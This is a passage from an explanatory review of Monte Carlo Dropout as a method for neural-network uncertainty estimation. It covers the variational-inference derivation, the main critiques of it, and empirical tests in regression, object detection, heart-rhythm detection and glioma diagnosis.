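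A related result suggests that joint effects are also sensitive to changes other than setting inputs to zero. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, studied networks whose weights follow independent bell-shaped distributions instead of being fixed. They approximated the random weights by adding noise to the inputs and early layers of an ordinary network, and proved that this noise disturbs high-order interactions more than low-order ones. Their measure of an interaction has the same form as the zero-baseline terms.

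Other kinds of noise can have a similar effect, as the product function shows. If k inputs all equal 1 and each is multiplied by independent noise with mean 1 and variance v, the product of the noisy inputs has variance (1+v)ᵏ − 1. Scaled Dropout is the case where v = p/(1-p).

Ren and Deng's team explicitly exclude Monte Carlo Dropout from their analysis. Their networks learn how much each weight should vary, so training can reduce the variation if a task requires complex interactions. By contrast, an ordinary Dropout rate is fixed in advance, so the network can adapt only through its weights.

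### How redundancy and placement change the spread

One way for the weights to adapt is to spread a signal over many units, so that losing a few of them hardly matters. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, analysed this in a very simple network that adds up K units, each of which Dropout may remove. They assumed that all the weights end up equal, as they expect with Dropout. If the average outcome in the training data is y, training to minimise the squared error gives

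variance = K · p(1-p) · y² / [K(1-p) + p]²

(Verdoja and Kyrki write p for the keep rate, so the formula here is converted.) With an average outcome of 10 and a Dropout rate of 0.5, the variance is 25 for a single unit and about 0.2 for 500 units. Verdoja and Kyrki trained networks with 500 units on two datasets with different amounts of noise and measured variances of 0.21 and 0.25.

The squared error under Dropout includes the variance across masks, so training favours solutions whose predictions vary little between masks. A network with many spare units can therefore show low uncertainty because it has many copies of the same signal.

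What this does to the bias against joint effects depends on where the copies are. Suppose first that Dropout acts before the network combines its inputs, and that m units carry a copy of each input. The network averages the copies of each input and then multiplies the k averages together. With scaled masks, each average has mean 1 and variance v = p/[m(1-p)], so the product again has variance (1+v)ᵏ − 1. At a rate of 0.5, this gives:

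| Copies of each input (m) | Variance for k = 1 | Variance for k = 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.041 | 4.1 |

Redundancy makes the variances of both joint and single-input effects much smaller, and it weakens the dependence of variance on the number of inputs. But a k-input effect still has at least k times the variance of a single-input effect, so a four-input effect has at least four times the variance.

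As with average predictions, this difference can disappear if Dropout acts after the network has formed the interaction. If 500 hidden units each detect that a patient takes both A and B, and the next layer only adds up their outputs, Verdoja and Kyrki's formula applies just as it would to 500 units that each detect drug C. Monte Carlo Dropout could even report less uncertainty for a joint effect than for a single-input effect of the same size, if more units carry the joint effect.

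Lost information is harder to recover with Input Dropout. If only one column of a hospital's records shows whether a patient takes drug A, no hidden layer can recover that information once a mask removes it. This is less of a problem for images, because neighbouring pixels often carry similar information. The bias against joint effects should therefore be strongest for Input Dropout on tables of distinct measurements, and weakest for Dropout in wide layers that come after the relevant interactions.

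Placing Dropout late can also make the reported uncertainty depend on the size of the prediction. In Verdoja and Kyrki's formula, the variance is proportional to the square of the output, so doubling a prediction doubles its standard deviation even if the evidence is equally good. They found a similar dependence in a small non-linear network, particularly when Dropout came just before the last linear layer. Non-linear layers after the last Dropout layer can reduce this dependence, so Verdoja and Kyrki suggest limiting Dropout to the inner parts of a network when its outputs vary widely. But this may put Dropout before the layers that combine the inputs, where the reported uncertainty again depends on the order of the effect.

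Even a bias term, a constant added in the last layer, can change the reported uncertainty. Verdoja and Kyrki trained a network on noisy data whose average was 0.5 for every input. With a bias term, training set all the weights to zero and the bias term to 0.5. Dropout does not remove the bias term, so the variance across masks was zero. Without a bias term, the variance was constant and depended on the Dropout rate.

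A bias term can hold only the part of a prediction that is the same for everyone. The joint harm from A and B affects only patients who take both, so it has to pass through units that Dropout can remove. A patient with an unusual combination of drugs may therefore get a wider error bar than a typical patient, simply because less of the prediction comes from the bias term.

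## Does Monte Carlo Dropout measure what a model does not know?

Gal and Ghahramani argue that training with Dropout is approximate Bayesian inference, the standard method for measuring the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data. If they are right, the spread across masks estimates epistemic uncertainty, and the oddities in the previous section are errors in approximating it. Otherwise, the spread may measure something else.

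### The posterior and its approximation

Bayesian inference treats the weights of a network as unknown quantities. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses which weights are plausible before anyone has seen the data. It then multiplies the prior probability of each setting of the weights by the probability that this setting gives to the data:

posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × probability of the data given w

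Rescaling the result so that it totals 1 gives the posterior. The prediction for a new patient is the average of the predictions from all settings of the weights, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. If several settings fit the data equally well but give different predictions for this patient, the spread of those predictions is the epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose the only unknown is a single average, each observation has a noise variance of 1, and the prior is flat (it favours no value). If n observations have a mean of 2, the posterior is a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1/n, so its variance is 0.1 after 10 observations and 0.0001 after 10,000.

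Networks have no such simple formula. Variational inference therefore replaces the posterior with the closest member, q, of a simpler family of distributions. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over q of the logarithm of q's probability divided by the posterior's. Minimising this divergence is the same as maximising

average under q of log(probability of the data) − KL divergence of q from the prior

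The first part rewards weights that fit the data, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. The method is practical because both parts can be estimated without knowing the posterior.

### Dropout training as variational inference

Gal and Ghahramani connect this to Dropout in four steps.

1. They start from a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that places a distribution directly on functions, and approximate it by a network whose weights have normal priors.
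2. They choose a q in which each unit's outgoing weights either take their learned values, with probability 1-p, or are all zero, with probability p. Drawing weights from q is then the same as drawing a Dropout mask.
3. They estimate how well q fits the data by drawing one mask for each training case, which is what Dropout training already does.
4. They show that, in a network with many hidden units, the divergence from the prior comes down to ordinary weight decay.

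The variational objective then matches the usual Dropout objective, apart from constants that don't affect the best weights. Training a network with Dropout before every layer of weights, and with suitable weight decay, therefore fits q. Each pass with Dropout on uses weights sampled from q. The mean of the outputs estimates the mean of the approximate Bayesian prediction, and their variance plus the noise term estimates its variance.

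This argument is strong because it derives the procedure from a general principle, covers networks of any depth, and connects the Dropout rate, the weight decay and the noise level in one formula. But Gal and Ghahramani warn that the approximate predictive distribution probably has many separate peaks, so a mean and a variance describe it only partially.

Gal and Ghahramani illustrate the benefit with about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the period covered by the training data, a network with Dropout off confidently predicted an absurd value. With Dropout on, the prediction was still absurd, but it came with a wide error band. Epistemic uncertainty should produce a wide band that far from the data, but the band could also have another cause. The outputs of this network's hidden units can grow without limit as the input moves away from the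 data, and larger outputs tend to vary more across masks. For a network whose units level off, the band was so narrow that Gal and Ghahramani drew it at eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible.

### Entropy and mutual information

For classification, analysts often summarise the passes by their predictive entropy or their mutual information. Suppose a network predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within a month, and c is the predicted probability that the patient will. The entropy of this prediction is

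H(c) = −c·ln(c) − (1−c)·ln(1−c)

It is zero when c is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 0.693 when c is 0.5. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average probability over all the passes. Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual passes. With only two passes, these measures can already tell two kinds of doubt apart:

| Probabilities on the two passes | Average probability | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of the passes | Mutual information |
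|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Both patients have the highest possible predictive entropy. For the patient in the top row, the two thinned networks make fairly confident but opposite predictions. For the other patient, both networks predict a probability of 50%. Analysts therefore usually read mutual information as epistemic uncertainty and the average entropy of the passes as aleatoric uncertainty.

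This reading is correct if the masks represent weight settings that remain plausible given the data. But the calculation is the same whatever causes the predictions to differ between passes. If a network predicts 0.9 when it keeps a certain unit and 0.1 when it drops that unit, the mutual information at a Dropout rate of 0.5 is 0.368, whether the network learned from 100 patients or 100 million.

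### Does the spread shrink as data accumulate?

In 2016, Ian Osband objected that Monte Carlo Dropout need not measure what a model does not know. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, corrected an error in his derivation and kept the conclusion. They prove that training with Dropout on many copies of a dataset gives the same distribution of outputs as training on one copy, if the loss function and the penalty on the weights stay the same. They call this result "somewhat contrived", since the copies add no information. But a Bayesian model that treats every case as independent would become more certain when trained on the copies, while Dropout does not respond to the number of cases.

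Their simplest example estimates a single average, as above. Take a network with one weight, a Dropout rate of 0.1 and observations with a mean of 2. Training sets the weight to 2, because passes that drop the weight give 0 whatever its value is. The output is then 2 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so

variance = 0.9 × 0.1 × 2² = 0.36

(Scaled masks give the same outputs.) The Monte Carlo Dropout variance stays at 0.36 as the number of observations grows from 10 to 10,000, while the posterior variance falls from 0.1 to 0.0001.

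By Verdoja and Kyrki's formula, spreading the prediction over 100 units lowers the variance to about 0.0044, again regardless of the amount of data. This variance is far too small after 10 observations, correct after about 225, and far too large after 10,000. In this example, adding a unit reduces the reported uncertainty about as much as 2.25 more observations should.

A spread that depends on the width of the network can be too small in one case and too large in another, which may explain why Dropout has attracted seemingly opposite complaints. In an experiment described in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), which Osband also co-wrote, the uncertainty from Dropout collapsed almost to zero wherever there were data, even though the data were noisy. The paper adds that this isn't necessarily a failure to approximate a Gaussian process.

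Osband and colleagues keep the weight penalty fixed, whereas Gal and Ghahramani derive a penalty that weakens in proportion to 1/N as the number of training cases N grows. This difference is a possible defence of Monte Carlo Dropout, because the weakening penalty makes the Dropout variance respond to copies of the data. In the one-weight network, however, the variance rises with more data when it should fall. With a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, the penalty pulls the weight down to 1.82 after 10 observations, which gives a Dropout variance of 0.30. As more data arrive, the pull weakens and the variance rises towards 0.36.

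The same problem appeared in a larger model when Osband and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units on a simple regression task with increasing amounts of data. The spread under Dropout did not converge, while the bootstrap uncertainty behaved much more reasonably. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016) also accepts that Dropout training is a form of variational inference, but describes the resulting uncertainty as "effectively fixed in advance" by the Dropout rate. One can therefore accept the derivation and still distrust the size of the error bars.

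### Why a fixed spread matters for decisions

Osband and colleagues focus mainly on systems that learn by trying out actions. A common strategy, Thompson sampling, is to choose each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. The system experiments a lot at first and should settle on the best action as evidence accumulates.

When Dropout replaces a posterior, the system draws a mask and picks the action that looks best under it. Osband and colleagues prove that in a choice between two options, the expected total loss from wrong choices grows in proportion to the number of choices made, because the system never stops making mistakes. Their proof relies on the extreme case where a mask removes every unit that supports the better option. At a Dropout rate of 0.1, this happens on 10% of passes if there is one such unit, but practically never if there are 100.

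Ordinary variation across masks can lead to bad decisions even with 100 units. Suppose one treatment works for 50% of patients and another for 51%, and a separate group of 100 units estimates each success rate. At a Dropout rate of 0.1, the estimates have standard deviations of about 0.017, which is larger than the difference between the treatments. A system that picks the treatment with the higher sampled estimate will choose the worse one about a third of the time, even after a million patients. With an exact posterior, it would almost never do so by then.

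A hospital that only wants to rank today's predictions by risk might not mind that the spread doesn't shrink from year to year. But anyone who wants to use the spread to judge whether collecting more data would help needs it to shrink.

### Learning the Dropout rate from data

One remedy is to learn the dropout rate from the data, as Gal, Hron and Kendall do in *Concrete Dropout* (2017). They thank Osband for discussions that led to the work. They report better calibration and uncertainty estimates, and less time spent trying different rates.

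Under the variational objective, a learned dropout rate can fall as data accumulate. The objective's second part rewards variety among the masks, which is greatest at a rate of 0.5. The weight of this part is fixed, while the penalty for fitting the data badly grows with every new observation. Removing units makes the fit worse, so the best rate falls.

We can work out how fast it falls using the example of a single average. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, uses a flat prior and chooses the rate that maximises the variational objective.

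| Source of the variance | After 10 observations | After 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Dropout, fixed rate of 0.1, 1 unit | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Dropout, fixed rate of 0.1, 100 units | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| Dropout, learned rate, 1 unit | 0.000000008 | practically 0 |
| Dropout, learned rate, 100 units | 0.039 | 0.0037 |

With 100 units, the learned dropout rate falls from about 0.50 to about 0.08. The variance therefore shrinks, which answers Osband's objection as he stated it, but only about tenfold, while the posterior variance shrinks a thousandfold. With one unit, the variance shrinks far too quickly. After 10 observations, the data have practically ruled out a weight of zero, so the rate drops to about two in a billion and the estimated uncertainty is almost zero, even though the average could still easily be 1.8 or 2.3.

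Osband and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms. They accept that learning the dropout rate improves the approximation in the long run, but point out that this does not guarantee how quickly the uncertainty shrinks or how close it is to the exact Bayesian answer.

*Concrete Dropout* also cites the common use of lower dropout rates in early layers as evidence for the variational account. But Lengerich and colleagues' account of interactions explains this practice too, so the practice is not evidence for one account over the other.

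### A set of possibilities that the data did not choose

The single unit with a learned rate fails because its weight can only be zero or the fitted value. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, the medical imaging researchers Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) make this their central criticism. They describe Monte Carlo Dropout as a mainstream "free lunch" in their field.

Suppose Dropout can remove each of two weights, whose fitted values are a and b. The approximate posterior then consists of the four points (a, b), (a, 0), (0, b) and (0, 0). Training can change a and b, but these two values determine all four points. Bayesian posteriors often have a single peak that is stretched in some direction, and four points at the corners of a rectangle cannot represent this shape. The separate peaks come from the method's design and would appear with any dataset.

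Drugs C and D show how this can put uncertainty in the wrong place. Each causes 5 units of harm, but suppose that doctors have always prescribed them together. However many patients the hospital has treated, its data show only that the two effects add up to 10. They could be 5 and 5, or 7 and 3, or 2 and 8. The hospital should be sure about a patient who takes both drugs and very unsure about one who takes only C. The table compares the exact posterior with Dropout at a rate of 0.1, for a model with one weight per drug, plenty of data and normal priors with a standard deviation of 10:

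| Patient takes | Exact posterior | Monte Carlo Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| C and D | 10 ± almost 0 | 9.5 ± 2.2 |
| C only | 5 ± 7.1 | 4.7 ± 1.6 |

Dropout gives more uncertainty in the case where the data determine the answer than in the case where they don't. Learning the dropout rate would not help, because with enough data the rate would fall almost to zero, and the model would then predict 5 units for the patient on C alone with hardly any uncertainty.

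### The example with 1,024 functions

Le Folgoc and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a curve built from ten overlapping bumps of random height. They generated noisy observations of the curve and fitted a model of exactly the right form, with one weight for each bump. Dropout can keep or remove each weight, so the approximate posterior contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions. The true curve was not among them, so it had zero probability under the approximate posterior. The exact posterior is a normal distribution with a single peak, so the separate functions come entirely from Dropout.

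They also calculated the KL divergence of each approximation from the exact posterior. It was between 0.8 and 4.2 for various normal approximations and infinite for Monte Carlo Dropout.

The zero probability and infinite divergence are less serious than they sound, because any finite set of weight settings would produce them. Le Folgoc and colleagues report the same two values for the ordinary method of using the single most probable setting. Even a million samples from the exact posterior would almost certainly not include the true curve, so its probability would still be zero and the divergence infinite. Predictions averaged over those samples would nevertheless be nearly identical to the exact posterior's predictions.

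The divergence between two distributions of weights can also be infinite when the divergence between their predictions is small. In the one-weight network after 10,000 observations, Dropout predicts a new observation from a normal distribution around 2 with probability 0.9, and from one around 0 with probability 0.1. The exact Bayesian prediction is almost the same as the larger component, so its divergence from the Dropout prediction is at most about −ln(0.9), or 0.11. The noise in individual observations hides most of the error. The error matters more when estimating the average itself, for which Dropout gives a variance of 0.36 instead of 0.0001.

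Yang and Yee (2023), in *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensemble in Multi-output Regression Task*, left Monte Carlo Dropout out of their study of missile aerodynamics because researchers dispute whether it is Bayesian. They instead used a deep ensemble, which trains several networks from different random starts and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions disagree. But a deep ensemble, like Monte Carlo Dropout, is a finite set of weight settings and gives the true model a probability of zero. A better reason to prefer the ensemble is that each of its networks is trained separately, whereas all the networks in Dropout are determined by one fitted network.

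### Is the training objective well defined?

A more technical dispute concerns whether the variational objective exists. The KL divergence compares two distributions and is undefined if one of them puts all its probability on points to which the other gives none. Dropout's q puts all its probability on a finite set of points, while a normal prior gives zero probability to any single point. Gal and Ghahramani noticed this problem and replaced each point with a very narrow normal distribution. They acknowledged that the divergence "blows-up" as the width approaches zero, but suggested that in practice the width could be so small that a computer would treat each distribution as a point.

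Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, examined whether this is legitimate. (Ghahramani is an author of both papers.) They proved that as the width shrinks, the divergence splits into a part that stays finite and a part that grows without limit but is the same for every setting of the learned weights. The growing part can therefore be ignored when comparing candidates. If two candidates have divergences s + 3 and s + 5, the first is better however large s becomes. Rounding all the weights to an ever finer grid, an alternative Gal proposed, leads to the same finite part.

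Hron and colleagues call this finite part the quasi-KL divergence. Minimising it changes the weights exactly as Gal and Ghahramani's objective does, so Dropout training needs no correction. They tested it by approximating a two-dimensional normal distribution with one confined to a line. The best line sensibly follows the direction in which the original varies most, but the approximation then shows no uncertainty in the perpendicular direction.

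The repair therefore makes the objective meaningful without showing that its solution is close to the posterior, and Hron and colleagues leave that question open. They also point out that the repaired objective doesn't give a lower bound on how probable the data are under the model. An ordinary variational objective does, and people can use that bound to choose settings such as the noise level. The missing bound could explain why users usually have to tune these settings on separate validation data.

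Their harshest criticism applies to a different method. In *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015), Kingma, Salimans and Welling multiply values by normally distributed noise instead of zeros and ones. Their prior treats every tenfold range of a weight's size (0.1 to 1, 0.01 to 0.1, and so on) as equally likely. There are infinitely many such ranges, so the total is infinite and the prior is not a proper probability distribution. Data can sometimes turn such a prior into a proper posterior, but generally not here, because weights very close to zero remain compatible with the data and infinitely many of the ranges lie near zero.

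Cutting the prior off at a smallest and largest weight size only hides the problem. Hron and colleagues consider a model with one weight and a single yes-or-no observation, where the posterior mean of the weight depends almost entirely on the limits the user sets. By their formula, it is about 1.9 for limits of 0.1 and 10, about 11 for 0.01 and 100, and about 72 for 0.001 and 1,000. They conclude that this method can still make good predictions, as a way of penalising complexity, but that its uncertainty estimates do not have their usual Bayesian meaning. Monte Carlo Dropout with a normal prior does not have this defect.

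### Dropout as a different model

Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo Dropout can be seen as a crude approximation to a different Bayesian model, rather than a poor approximation to the original one. In this model, every weight has a switch that is off with probability p. Training finds a single best value for each weight but never updates the switches. At prediction time, the method draws them from their prior, which doesn't depend on the data.

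In the example with one weight, this means starting with a 10% chance that the weight is switched off. If it were off, 10 observations with a noise variance of 1 would be very unlikely to average 2. Bayes' rule would reduce the chance that it is off from 10% to about 1 in 4 billion, but Monte Carlo Dropout still switches the weight off on 10% of passes.

On this view, the spread shows how much a prediction depends on units that are randomly removed at a rate the user chose. It can still be useful, for example if predictions that depend heavily on a few units are also wrong more often. Whether this holds depends on the network and the data, and the Bayesian derivation does not guarantee it.

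## How has Monte Carlo Dropout done in tests?

Researchers have tested whether Monte Carlo Dropout reports more uncertainty where training data are missing, whether its intervals and probabilities are calibrated, and whether it assigns higher uncertainty to wrong predictions than to right ones, which would let a person review the doubtful cases.

A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. An uncalibrated estimate can still rank the riskier predictions correctly. Conversely, if a hospital predicts every patient's length of stay with an interval of the same width, just wide enough to cover 90% of all stays, the intervals are calibrated on average but don't show which predictions are riskier.

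### Gaps in the data

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested the method on data with a gap. They drew 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a sine wave plus a random parabola, with inputs from −1.3 to 1.3 but none between −0.5 and 0.5. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 units, with a Dropout rate of 0.15 in both layers at prediction time.

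They compared the results with those of two Bayesian methods, a Gaussian process and a small neural network. They sampled the network's weights from the posterior with an algorithm that approaches the exact answer if it runs for long enough.

All three methods fitted the curve better with more data. The 95% bands of the two Bayesian methods widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The Dropout band had nearly the same width everywhere, and was sometimes narrower where there were no data. Raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2 made the Dropout band wider, but the band still did not widen in the gap.

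The team found the same thing in two dimensions. They trained a network with two layers of 124 units on 10,000 points from a surface, all of them outside a circle. Inside the circle, the surface had ripples that no method could have predicted from the points outside, so higher variance was the only possible warning. The Gaussian process, trained on 500 points to reach a similar fit, reported higher variance inside the circle. The Dropout variance stayed constant, although the network's errors there were large.

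For networks with one hidden layer, there is a mathematical reason for this. If Dropout acts on that layer, the variance at an input x is

variance = c · Σ [wᵢ · hᵢ(x)]²

Here hᵢ(x) is the value of hidden unit i, wᵢ is its outgoing weight, and c depends only on the Dropout rate. If the units replace negative values with zero, as most do, each squared term is a convex function of x, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line joining any two of its points. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so the variance inside a gap can't exceed the larger of the variances at its two edges, however wide the gap is and whatever the Dropout rate.

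*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* proves limits of this kind for networks with one hidden layer. It also proves that deeper networks can in principle have higher uncertainty inside a gap, but in its experiments the problem could persist in deeper networks after training. Djupskås and colleagues' results with two-layer networks are consistent with those experiments.

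The flat band is consistent with the very wide one in Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide example. That prediction lay far beyond the data, where the values of the hidden units can grow much larger than they can inside a gap.

Djupskås and colleagues repeated the one-dimensional test from four random starts. The fitted curves differed, but the bands had the same flat shape each time. When they combined the predictions of networks from different starts, the band widened in the gap and beyond the data, much like the Bayesian bands.

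This is because the combined variance is the average variance across masks within each network plus the variance between the networks' mean predictions. Suppose the variance across masks is 0.04 everywhere, and the variance between the networks is 0.01 near the data and 0.36 in the gap. The combined variance then rises from 0.05 near the data to 0.40 in the gap. The whole increase comes from disagreement between the networks, which is what a deep ensemble measures. In the experiment, the combined band came even closer to the Bayesian ones when the networks had been trained without Dropout.

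Djupskås and colleagues tested small networks on simple functions, and they tuned the settings once and then kept them fixed. Verdoja and Kyrki had already found that the size of the spread depends on the Dropout rate and the architecture, so other settings would have given wider or narrower bands, but it is less clear whether those bands would have had the right shape. Djupskås and colleagues say more experiments are needed before anyone can fully reject the method.

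### Inputs unlike the training data

In practice, the training data may lack a whole kind of input. In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) studied three object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in an image and name them. They trained the detectors on ordinary photographs and tested them on COCO-O, which shows familiar objects in bad weather, cartoons, sketches and tattoos.

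Accuracy fell sharply as the images became less like the training photographs, while predictive entropy rose consistently but only slightly. A user who saw only the entropy would have badly underestimated the drop in accuracy. The team found nearly the same response with stochastic depth, a related method that skips whole blocks of layers at random, so the weak response is not peculiar to Dropout. They did not test deep ensembles.

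Some of the mismatch may come from how detectors work. If a detector misses an object, its accuracy score falls, but it makes no prediction whose entropy could rise. Detectors also discard boxes below a confidence threshold before anyone calculates the uncertainty, and Müller and colleagues note that the results are sensitive to this threshold.

A test on heart-rhythm detection avoids that complication, because its networks give an answer for every input. In *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues (2026) studied how disturbances in a wrist sensor's signal, called artefacts, affect the detection of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. They trained one network on the raw signal and another on a few calculated features, such as how much the time between heartbeats varies. They then simulated 260,000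 signals of 25 seconds each, most of them with an artefact of 4, 8 or 12 seconds.

Sensitivity is the share of signals with atrial fibrillation that a network detects, and specificity is the share of the other signals that it correctly clears. Subtracting the losses that the team reports from the scores on clean signals gives these results for 12-second artefacts:

| Artefact | Raw signal: sensitivity | Raw signal: specificity | Features: sensitivity | Features: specificity |
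|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Device shifts on the wrist | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Forearm motion | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Hand motion | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Poor skin contact | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The team ran 50 passes per signal with Dropout on and averaged the predictive entropy over all signals of each kind. Entropy rose with the Dropout rate for both networks. For the raw-signal network, entropy depended less on the artefact's duration, although longer artefacts clearly reduced that network's sensitivity.

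Entropy is a misleading way to compare the two networks. The raw-signal network had higher entropy on clean signals than the feature network did when the device shifted on the wrist. Half of the signals contained atrial fibrillation, so the table implies that the raw-signal network was wrong on about 11% of the clean signals, and the feature network, despite its lower entropy, on about 25% of those with a 12-second shift.

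Sološenko and colleagues suggest that the raw-signal network has higher entropy because it relies on more interacting features, which would fit the account of Lengerich and colleagues. A simpler explanation may be that the raw-signal network had dropout on three layers and the feature network on only one, so the raw-signal network's predictions would probably have varied more regardless of feature interactions.

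Because the entropies are averages, they don't show whether high entropy identifies the individual signals that a network gets wrong. The paper reports that discarding uncertain results removed up to 64% of false alarms, but that result comes from conformal prediction, a method separate from Dropout.

### Calibration

The clearest failure of calibration comes from nuclear physics. In *Machine learning methods for spectroscopic information recovery under ultrafast photon pileup*, Vavrek, MacDonald and Lai (2026) trained a network on simulated pulses in which a radiation detector receives many photons at once. The network estimates what fraction of the energy came from the source of interest rather than the background. Its typical error was 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1.

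The team ran 200 passes per pulse with Dropout on. The average standard deviation across masks was 0.035, about a quarter of the typical error. Multiplying all the error bars by 5.7 corrected them best. If the errors were normally distributed, 90% intervals that are too narrow by this factor would cover only about 23% of cases. The gap between stated and actual coverage, averaged over all confidence levels, was 33 percentage points.

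Although these error bars failed as intervals, they still gave some information about which predictions to trust, because pulses with a larger spread had larger errors on average.

Two features of the set-up probably made the intervals narrower. The network had a single Dropout layer, close to the output, and Vavrek and colleagues suggest that Dropout throughout the network might work better. They also used only the spread across masks and left out the noise term that Gal and Ghahramani add. When photons arrive together, some of the information about where they came from is permanently lost, so even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would give intervals that are too narrow. The result shows that the spread across masks can't serve as an error bar for the outcome, but it is weaker evidence about whether the spread is right for epistemic uncertainty alone.

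For classification, the usual measure is the expected calibration error. It groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For example, if the predictions in a group have an average confidence of 90% but are right 80% of the time, the gap is 10 points.

Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, measured it on an artificial dataset of two noisy rings of points. They compared ordinary Monte Carlo Dropout with versions that add a penalty for high entropy to the training objective and use a search algorithm to choose settings such as the Dropout rate and the number of hidden units:

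| Noise in the data | Ordinary | Penalty only | Grey Wolf search | Particle Swarm search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.06 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.07 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 4.5 | 8.2 |

The Grey Wolf search roughly halved the calibration error, while accuracy rose by at most half a percentage point. Settings that give good accuracy can therefore still give poor calibration. The other search was less reliable and achieved little at the highest noise level. The accuracies change in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests a test set of about 200 examples, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

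The Dropout rate also affected calibration in a much larger medical study. Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, trained a network on brain scans from 1,466 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, and tested it on 236 others. From each scan, the network outlines the tumour and predicts its grade and two genetic features that matter for treatment: mutation of the IDH gene and loss of two chromosome segments (1p/19q co-deletion).

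They tried Dropout rates from 0.2 to 0.6. The calibration error was lowest at 0.25 for the IDH mutation and the grade, and at 0.2 for the co-deletion. Both calibration and the ability to tell the classes apart generally got worse at higher rates. Since 0.2 was the lowest rate they tried, the best rate for the co-deletion may be lower. The reported uncertainty rose roughly in proportion to the rate, although the patients and their scans stayed the same.

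These figures describe the calibration of the class probabilities after averaging over the passes. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues point out that the figures do not show whether the uncertainty estimates themselves are calibrated.

### Finding the wrong predictions

Monte Carlo Dropout does better when the task is only to find likely errors. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues measured this by the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A useless uncertainty estimate scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

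They used 30 passes at a rate of 0.25, and compared the results with a deep ensemble of five networks and with a combination that leaves Dropout on in all five. For the tumour outline, an error means a poor overlap with the outline drawn by experts. All the columns except the mutual information column use predictive entropy:

| Task | Errors with Dropout | Dropout | Dropout, mutual information | Deep ensemble | Both combined |
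|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDH mutation | 18% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 1p/19q co-deletion | 10% | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tumour grade | 29% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Tumour outline | 17% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Every score is well above 0.5, and Dropout does about as well as the ensemble, which requires training five networks. For tumour grade, the network was wrong on 29% of all patients. If doctors kept only its most certain predictions, the error rate would be 12%, averaged over every possible cut-off.

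This is good evidence for the method, because the test patients came from different image collections than the training patients. The comparison may slightly overstate how well Dropout did, because the team chose the dropout rate of 0.25 after looking at results on the same test set. The ensemble also produced fewer poor outlines (13% against 17%), an advantage not reflected in the scores.

The mutual information column is harder to reconcile with the theory behind the method, which treats mutual information as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. For the co-deletion and the tumour grade, mutual information was clearly worse than predictive entropy at finding errors. The average entropy of the individual passes, the aleatoric part, scored 0.84 and 0.79 on these two tasks, as well as predictive entropy did. Most of the useful signal there came from uncertainty within each pass, not from disagreement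 between passes. The entropy of a single pass with Dropout off might have found many of the same errors, but the comparison didn't test this because its three methods all use several passes or several networks.

The co-deletion result needs particular caution. Only 25 of the 230 patients with a known status had the co-deletion. Judging from its accuracy on each class, the network missed about 22 of them and rarely made the opposite mistake. When almost every answer is "no" and almost every error is a missed "yes", ranking patients by uncertainty is nearly the same as ranking them by the predicted probability of a "yes". The two rankings score almost the same, at 0.84 and 0.85. The uncertainty is useful here mainly because the network's cut-off for answering "yes" is badly suited to the data.

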